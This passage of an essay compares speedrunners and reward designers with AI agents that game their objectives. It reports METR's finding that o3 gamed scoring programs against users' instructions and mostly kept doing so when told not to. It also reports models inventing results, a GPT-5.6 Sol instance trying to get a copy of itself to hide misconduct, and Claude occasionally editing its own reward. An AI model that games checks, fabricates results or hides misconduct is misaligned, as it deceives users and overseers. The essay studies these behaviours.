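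| A model looks for an answer file that doesn't exist | Doubtful | No |

The last case comes from METR, which counted it as reward hacking because it looked like a habit from training, but wasn't sure that it should. Specification gaming requires an agent to satisfy the literal statement of an objective. The fourth case, which is at the centre of the dispute, has two such statements, the scoring program and the user's instructions. It seems clearest to say that o3 gamed the scoring program and disobeyed the user. If there is no scoring program and the user isn't fooled, the model has only disobeyed, and calling that specification gaming adds nothing.

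One proposal is to use separate names for exploiting a faulty reward in training and for cheating on a task that someone has set in words. The two often occur together but don't have to. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models became preoccupied with goblins in 2026 because a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned them. The reward was faulty, but the models hadn't cheated on a task. A model might also learn persistence from sound rewards and later cheat when it gets stuck. METR's tests alone can't show whether faulty rewards caused o3's cheating, and repairing the rewards would help only if they did.

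### Describing a violation and intending one

o3's ten answers show that it could recognise its plan as something the user wouldn't want. They don't show that it had made this judgement before it cheated, because METR's question may have prompted it. Nor do they show any special knowledge of its own motives. A second model that had never seen the task might give the same answer after reading the plan. Researchers could check this by asking one, and if the answers matched, they would have evidence only that both models could apply the idea of a user's intention.

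What a model writes before it acts is better evidence. Rogero quotes reasoning by OpenAI models in training that includes the phrase "Let's hack." In Thaman's benchmark, 72 percent of the exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit justification, but the typical justification described the shortcut as a sensible way to save time. One model invented its results and called this "prioritizing producing a valid submission", which stated a plan without describing it as a violation. The other 28 percent of exploits came with no justification, and written reasoning can leave out things that influenced a model's choice.

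Intention in a fuller sense would mean that the model's aims and beliefs helped produce the cheating. To test for this, researchers have to change what the model has been told and see whether it acts differently. OpenAI and Apollo Research did something like this with o3, according to Rogero. They trained it on different claims about what users, developers and the grading program preferred, then tested it where these preferences conflicted. o3 increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed. This is stronger evidence than an answer to a question because it suggests information about the grader affected what the model did.

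Attempts to hide cheating would also suggest that a model represents other people's likely objections. During the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported incidents to METR, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. But concealment can also be a trained habit. If developers penalise the cheating they detect, training favours whatever they miss, as METR had warned a year earlier. In METR's 2025 tests, o3 didn't try to hide its cheating and often explained what it was doing in notes beside its code, whereas a person using a loophole usually wants to be able to deny it.

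Whether language models know when they are gaming a task depends partly on what "know" means. If it means being able to apply a rule to a case, o3 often knew. We usually expect more of people, because someone who knows that an act is against the rules tends to be at least somewhat less likely to do it. METR's paid testers almost never cheated, even though they could have gained money by doing so. o3 could identify the violation, but telling it not to cheat made little difference.

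## Do players understand reward hacking from the inside?

Anyone who has spent an evening killing the same respawning enemies for loot may feel that they know why the boat in CoastRunners kept circling its lagoon. Whether they do depends on what understanding means. It could mean having the concept of gaming a rule, well enough to recognise a case and tell it from bad play. It could mean being able to predict how others will exploit a particular rule, or to write a better one. It could also mean knowing what it is like to be the exploiter.

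People can have one of these without the others. A burglar may know which locks are easy to pick but not how to design a better one, and a locksmith may know both without ever having robbed a house.

### Having the concept

Players are familiar with the idea of reward hacking, but so are people who never play games. Krakovna and colleagues write that everyone has experienced specification gaming, and give the example of a student who is rewarded for good homework and copies a classmate's answers. If experiences like this are enough to teach the idea, even long experience of speedrunning probably adds little to a player's understanding of it.

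Speedrunning gives players practice in judging whether a trick relies on faulty code or only on legal moves, and whether the run's category allows it. Researchers ask similar questions about agents. But when players call something an exploit, they usually imagine somebody who saw an opportunity and took it, and an agent may do the same thing without recognizing an opportunity.

### Predicting where a rule will fail

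The essayist Gwern, in *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, argues that speedrunners, hackers, burglars and stage magicians share a way of thinking. Most people accept a system as it appears. They see a video game as walls, speed limits and levels in a fixed order, while a speedrunner treats it as numbers in memory and asks what else can be done with them. In Gwern's burglary example, a thief wanted something from a hotel office with a closely guarded door, so he broke into the adjacent suite and cut through the back of the closet with a drywall knife.

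Gwern calls this "unseeing" and quotes a 2008 example from the security expert Bruce Schneier that doesn't involve computers. A toy company sold ant farms with no ants in the box. The buyer filled in a card with an address, and the company posted live ants there. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants could come by post. Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address a customer wrote on the card.

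According to Gwern, ordinary users want a system to work when they use it correctly, and forget to check whether it also works when misused. The ant company's card works for honest customers, but it also works for someone who wants to send ants to an enemy. The robot arm's reward had the same weakness, because the arm could raise the bottom face of its Lego block by flipping the block instead of stacking it. People who habitually check for this weakness should be better at predicting exploits, whatever the rules are about.

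People who have learned to see things this way sometimes describe the change. Vincent Ocasla, who built Magnasanti in SimCity, talked about his citizens' health as an expense that his population target didn't justify. In *Hacking*, the blogger tjburns08 applies Gwern's idea to martial arts, arguing that films had given people a false picture of fighting, and that a fighter who took the fight to the ground quickly could avoid most of the blows and win with chokes. A commenter on an essay by Karlsson, by contrast, described the ordinary view: "I play Zelda and see villages and hens."

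These accounts describe how a system looks to someone who already knows how to exploit it, but they don't show whether that person could read a new rule and predict where it will fail. The EVE Online players come closer, because they looked for weaknesses in CCP's formula before its release. But threecreepio, who knew the code of Super Mario Bros. extremely well, was confident that code execution in it was impossible. We know about both predictions because somebody eventually found an exploit, and players have less reason to write about formulas they studied and couldn't break.

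Knowing the particular game may also matter more than a general talent for finding loopholes. A keen NetHack player who knew that the test for finding the Oracle checked only appearances might well have thought of hallucination, while someone who had found exploits in a dozen other games but never played NetHack probably wouldn't have.

Gwern's essay also suggests why players might miss some of what agents find. The more someone knows about how a system is supposed to work, the more they have to unsee. Gwern says evolutionary AI can't understand the intended design, so it can't give that design too much weight and may try things a player would never think of.

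### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

The evidence about people who design rewards is better. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to train an agent on a small game. Seventeen were PhD students, one was a postdoctoral researcher, and the rest were master's students or advanced undergraduates. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

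The game takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps fed as possible. It counts as fed only if it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step, and it has to go to the water to drink. The participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of four states. The table compares one participant's rewards with the true measure of success.

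| State of the agent | True measure | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

With the participant's numbers, an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.5 a step without ever eating. The numbers still look sensible, since the best state earns the most and the worst loses a little.

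Suppose the food is nine steps away, the greatest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. A lucky agent reaches it before becoming thirsty, eats for about ten steps until thirst sets in, and walks back. It earns roughly

9 × 0.5 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 0.05 = 14.05

in 28 steps. Staying at the water for 28 steps earns 14, so even a lucky trip barely pays. Most trips aren't lucky, because the chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent. If the food is only three steps away, a lucky trip earns 11.35 in 16 steps, compared with 8 for staying put, and the agent does better by going to eat.

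Booth and colleagues calculated the best behaviour under each participant's rewards and compared it with the best behaviour under the true measure. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were close together, but only 14 did when they were as far apart as possible. Participants had only four numbers to choose, yet 16 of them wrote a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts.

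The main cause was that people judged each state separately. In the session notes, 83 percent of participants said, in effect, that one state was best, another was worst and the rest fell in between. Only 30 percent mentioned that an agent adds up its rewards over time, so a small reward it can keep collecting may add up to more than a large one, as in CoastRunners.

One of them was the participant whose rewards appear in the table. They said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward function they chose gave 0.5 for that state. They may have noticed the problem only after submitting it, since the researchers also asked questions then. Either way, recognising the exploit didn't ensure that their own reward function was free of it.

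Nearly everyone (97 percent) added extra rewards to guide the agent, although every available algorithm could learn from the true measure alone. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy say in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's real goals with things they think will help achieve them. In this game, drinking is useful only because it lets the agent eat. An agent that earns enough reward for not being thirsty has no reason to go on to the food.

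Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, which here means tailoring a reward function so closely to one learning algorithm that it works badly with others. They took the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, and tested every reward function these people had tried with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68 percent), a reward function they had tried but not submitted did clearly better than their final choice with at least one algorithm.

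"Clearly better" meant 20,000 more fed steps over 5,000 training games, a fairly low bar of four more steps per 200-step game. Some differences were much larger. One participant passed over a reward function that kept an agent fed for an average of 28 steps a game and submitted one that kept it fed for 0.2. But the researchers had replaced the participants' own algorithms with standard ones, so a submission that did badly in this test may have worked well when the participant tried it.

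This sensitivity to the algorithm limits how much anyone can predict from the rule alone. In another of the paper's experiments, an agent trained with one algorithm stayed fed for about 46 steps a game, while an agent trained with a different algorithm on the same reward function stayed fed for almost none. A min-maxer might correctly work out the best strategy under that reward and still be wrong about what the second agent would do, because that agent never learned the strategy. Players know a lot about how people learn games, but that knowledge may be a poor guide to how a particular algorithm learns one.

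### Would players do any better?

Neither Booth and colleagues nor Dharna and colleagues tested whether experience with games helps people foresee exploits. Dharna and colleagues chose their anecdotes because the AI's behaviour was surprising. If experts foresaw 95 of every 100 exploits, a collection of surprises would contain only the other five, so it can show that experts sometimes fail to foresee exploits but not how often.

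Min-maxers might do well. The most common mistake in the thirsty-agent study was forgetting what the agent could collect repeatedly, and min-maxers routinely consider this when they compare damage per second or loot per hour. None of these studies tests that guess.

Researchers could test whether players understand reward hacking better than non-players by showing unfamiliar reward functions to both groups, matched for background in mathematics and programming. Each person would predict the best-scoring behaviour, and the researchers would compare the answers with what trained agents did. They could then ask everyone to repair the rewards. The study would need to be larger than Booth and colleagues'. If 47 percent of non-players and 67 percent of players wrote rewards that worked, the study would need about 90 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the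 usual 5 percent significance level. Even then, people who are already good at finding loopholes may be more likely to take up speedrunning, so a difference wouldn't prove that playing had taught them anything.

Fixing a rule also takes more than noticing how to break it. Almost anyone who sees the arm flip the Lego block can say what went wrong. Krakovna and colleagues explain that a better rule would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A designer can easily leave out one of these conditions, and an agent may then find another way to score without stacking anything.

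Speedrunners have practice at writing rules, since their communities define categories and revise them when somebody finds a new trick. But a community can look at a strange run, discuss what its members wanted from the category and decide whether the run counts. A reward function has to score every action without that discussion, including actions nobody has thought of. Experience with categories might teach someone to expect surprises, but it gives less practice in writing a rule that has to work without a moderator.

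People who design rewards don't rely much on foresight either. Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92 percent said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. Someone good at finding exploits could help by looking for faults in each attempt, even if they couldn't write the next version themselves.

### Caring about a score for an hour

Players might still understand what it is like to pursue a score by unintended means. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Games and the art of agency* that players can take on a goal temporarily for the sake of the experience. Someone with no general interest in putting balls through hoops can care about it intensely for an hour and then stop. Nguyen calls such a goal a disposable end and says, in a passage that the philosopher Camp quotes, that people can get rid of one "without doing significant damage"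 to their lasting values.

Nguyen's 2026 book, *The Score*, develops this idea. According to a New Yorker review on Penguin Random House's page for the book, he thinks games can teach people "the distinction between goals and purposes". In a party game, your goal may be to win while your purpose is to enjoy an evening with friends. A speedrunner's goal is to reach the credits quickly, but their purpose might be to solve a difficult puzzle, as it seems to have been for the team that achieved code execution in Super Mario Bros.

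This fits Suits's idea that players accept rules for the sake of the activity. It also means players usually have much more in mind than the score. They often know what the designers wanted and enjoy finding a way around it. They can also decide that an exploit has made the game boring and stop using it, although some of Johnson's Civilization players found that difficult.

Elijah Millgram argues that games can't be a guide to life because their goals are fixed, whereas in life we have to decide what our goals should be. Nguyen replies in *Games Unlike Life* that players do deliberate about goals when they consider which games to play. The boat in CoastRunners had a fixed objective, as players do in Millgram's account, but it lacked the choice Nguyen describes because it selected neither the game nor the objective.

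### When the score takes over

Nguyen also describes people who can't put the score aside so easily. In value capture, a person has rich or still-developing values, meets a simplified version of them, and lets the simple version dominate their decisions. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a couple on a long European holiday with one of his relatives. The couple wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily Fitbit target. Nguyen doubts they ever consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

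Using a metric isn't by itself value capture. Someone who wants to feel healthier might aim for a number of steps each day, check every few months whether it is helping, and change the target if it isn't. They still judge the target by their own idea of health, and the step count is only a proxy for it.

Nguyen thinks the main difference between games and institutional scoring is choice, according to the Tanner Humanities Center's *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026), which reports on a talk about *The Score*. People choose to play a game and can step back to ask whether it was worth the effort. Someone whose values have been captured by a metric can no longer do this.

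The loss needn't be permanent. 99% Invisible's *The Score* recounts how Nguyen himself came to treat rankings as the measure of success in philosophy, though nobody had told him to. He became so bored with his work that he nearly left the profession. He then stopped trying to climb the rankings and followed his curiosity instead.

A person in this state seems closer to the boat than a speedrunner does, because a single number determines what they do. But value capture requires the person to have other values, at least half-formed, that the metric can displace. The couple on holiday presumably liked opera, or at least had reasons to spend time with their friends. The boat started with no interest in racing that points could replace. It also couldn't get bored and decide to try something else, as Nguyen did. To stop it circling, its designers would have had to change the reward or the training.

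### Does an agent want its reward?

Even the comparison with the couple may overstate the similarity, because they wanted more steps and it isn't clear that the boat wanted more points. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward shapes what an agent does but usually doesn't become the agent's goal.

Turner's example is a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin, with a person pressing a button to reward it each time it succeeds. Each press strengthens the parts of the robot's decision-making that led to success, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot didn't succeed by thinking about the button, so training has not strengthened any interest in it. Turner sees no reason why the robot should try to press the button if it later discovers that the button produces reward.

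The invented agent that chose between a target and an exit shows how this is possible. Rewards changed its preferences, and it could act on those preferences without knowing what a reward was or estimating how much each option would earn.

Turner uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that would reliably choose reward over completing its task if it could have only one. Training selects for behaviour that gets reward, but Turner says this doesn't show that the agent cares about reward. Evolution similarly selected organisms for passing on their genes, but it didn't produce organisms whose main aim is to do so.

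If Turner is right, a player who imagines being the agent may predict its behavior wrongly. Players who farm one cave for loot will go to a better cave as soon as they hear about it, because they want the loot. An agent with a habit of visiting the first cave might keep going there, even if the better cave were next door, until it happened to try the better one. Asking "What would I do if I wanted as many points as possible?" can reveal the exploits a rule allows, but may give a poor idea of which ones an agent will learn.

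Turner's essay is about methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without giving it a model of how its actions affect the world. Other methods explicitly estimate future reward. One is value iteration, which Booth and colleagues used to find the best behaviour in their game. It estimates the future reward from every state, then picks the actions that lead to the highest estimates. A player's reasoning is much closer to value iteration than to the methods Turner discusses. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports that Gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

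### Models that can describe the gap

In 2022 Turner thought that an agent would learn to care about other things before it knew anything about reward, so thoughts about reward would come too late to become its main motive. Turner withdrew that argument in a later post under the name TurnTrout. Language models learn the concept of reward from human writing before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. A model may also have read that clever AI systems always try to get reward, and behave accordingly.

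Since 2022, Turner has come to think reward-seeking is more likely, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude gradually towards changing its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner distinguishes reward-seeking from specification gaming, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers. Language models often do this, but they can do it without caring about reward for its own sake.

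The experiment only modestly supports Turner's view. It tested whether the model would tamper with its reward, but a model could care about reward without tampering with it. Turner acknowledges that researchers can't reliably tell why a model chose an action, since different motives can lead to the same behaviour.

A model's statements don't settle what motivates it. If it writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may just mean that it wants to do well, or it may be repeating a way of talking about AI from its training data. It might also want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. A speedrunner's talk about points could be just as ambiguous, but we could ask why they play and see whether they continue when nobody is keeping score.

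The objection that an agent has no idea what its designers wanted is therefore much weaker for a language model such as o3, which could tell METR that its plan went against the user's intention. In this respect, o3 was more like a player than the boat was. But players often enjoy knowing that a trick isn't what the designer had in mind, or choose a game because of it, and o3's answers give us no reason to think it did either.

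One case in Nguyen's account of value capture may be closer to o3's behaviour. He describes an academic who would still say they care about truth and understanding, but who judges each article by its citation count and where it appears. Nguyen calls this application capture, in which a person's stated values stay the same but metrics determine what they do. Similarly, o3 gave the right answer about what the user wanted, but its actions followed the scoring program.

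A student who has come to care only about grades might therefore recognise more of themselves in o3 than a speedrunner would. But the comparison is limited, because we have good reason to think the student once wanted to learn something, while a model may be able to describe a user's wishes without ever having cared about them. These experiments also can't show whether being a language model feels like anything, so they can't show that a player knows what it is like.

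Players can also usually stop using an exploit when the rules change. A speedrunner who moves to a category that bans a trick can leave it out, even after years of practising it. By contrast, o3 usually kept planning to cheat after METR asked it not to.
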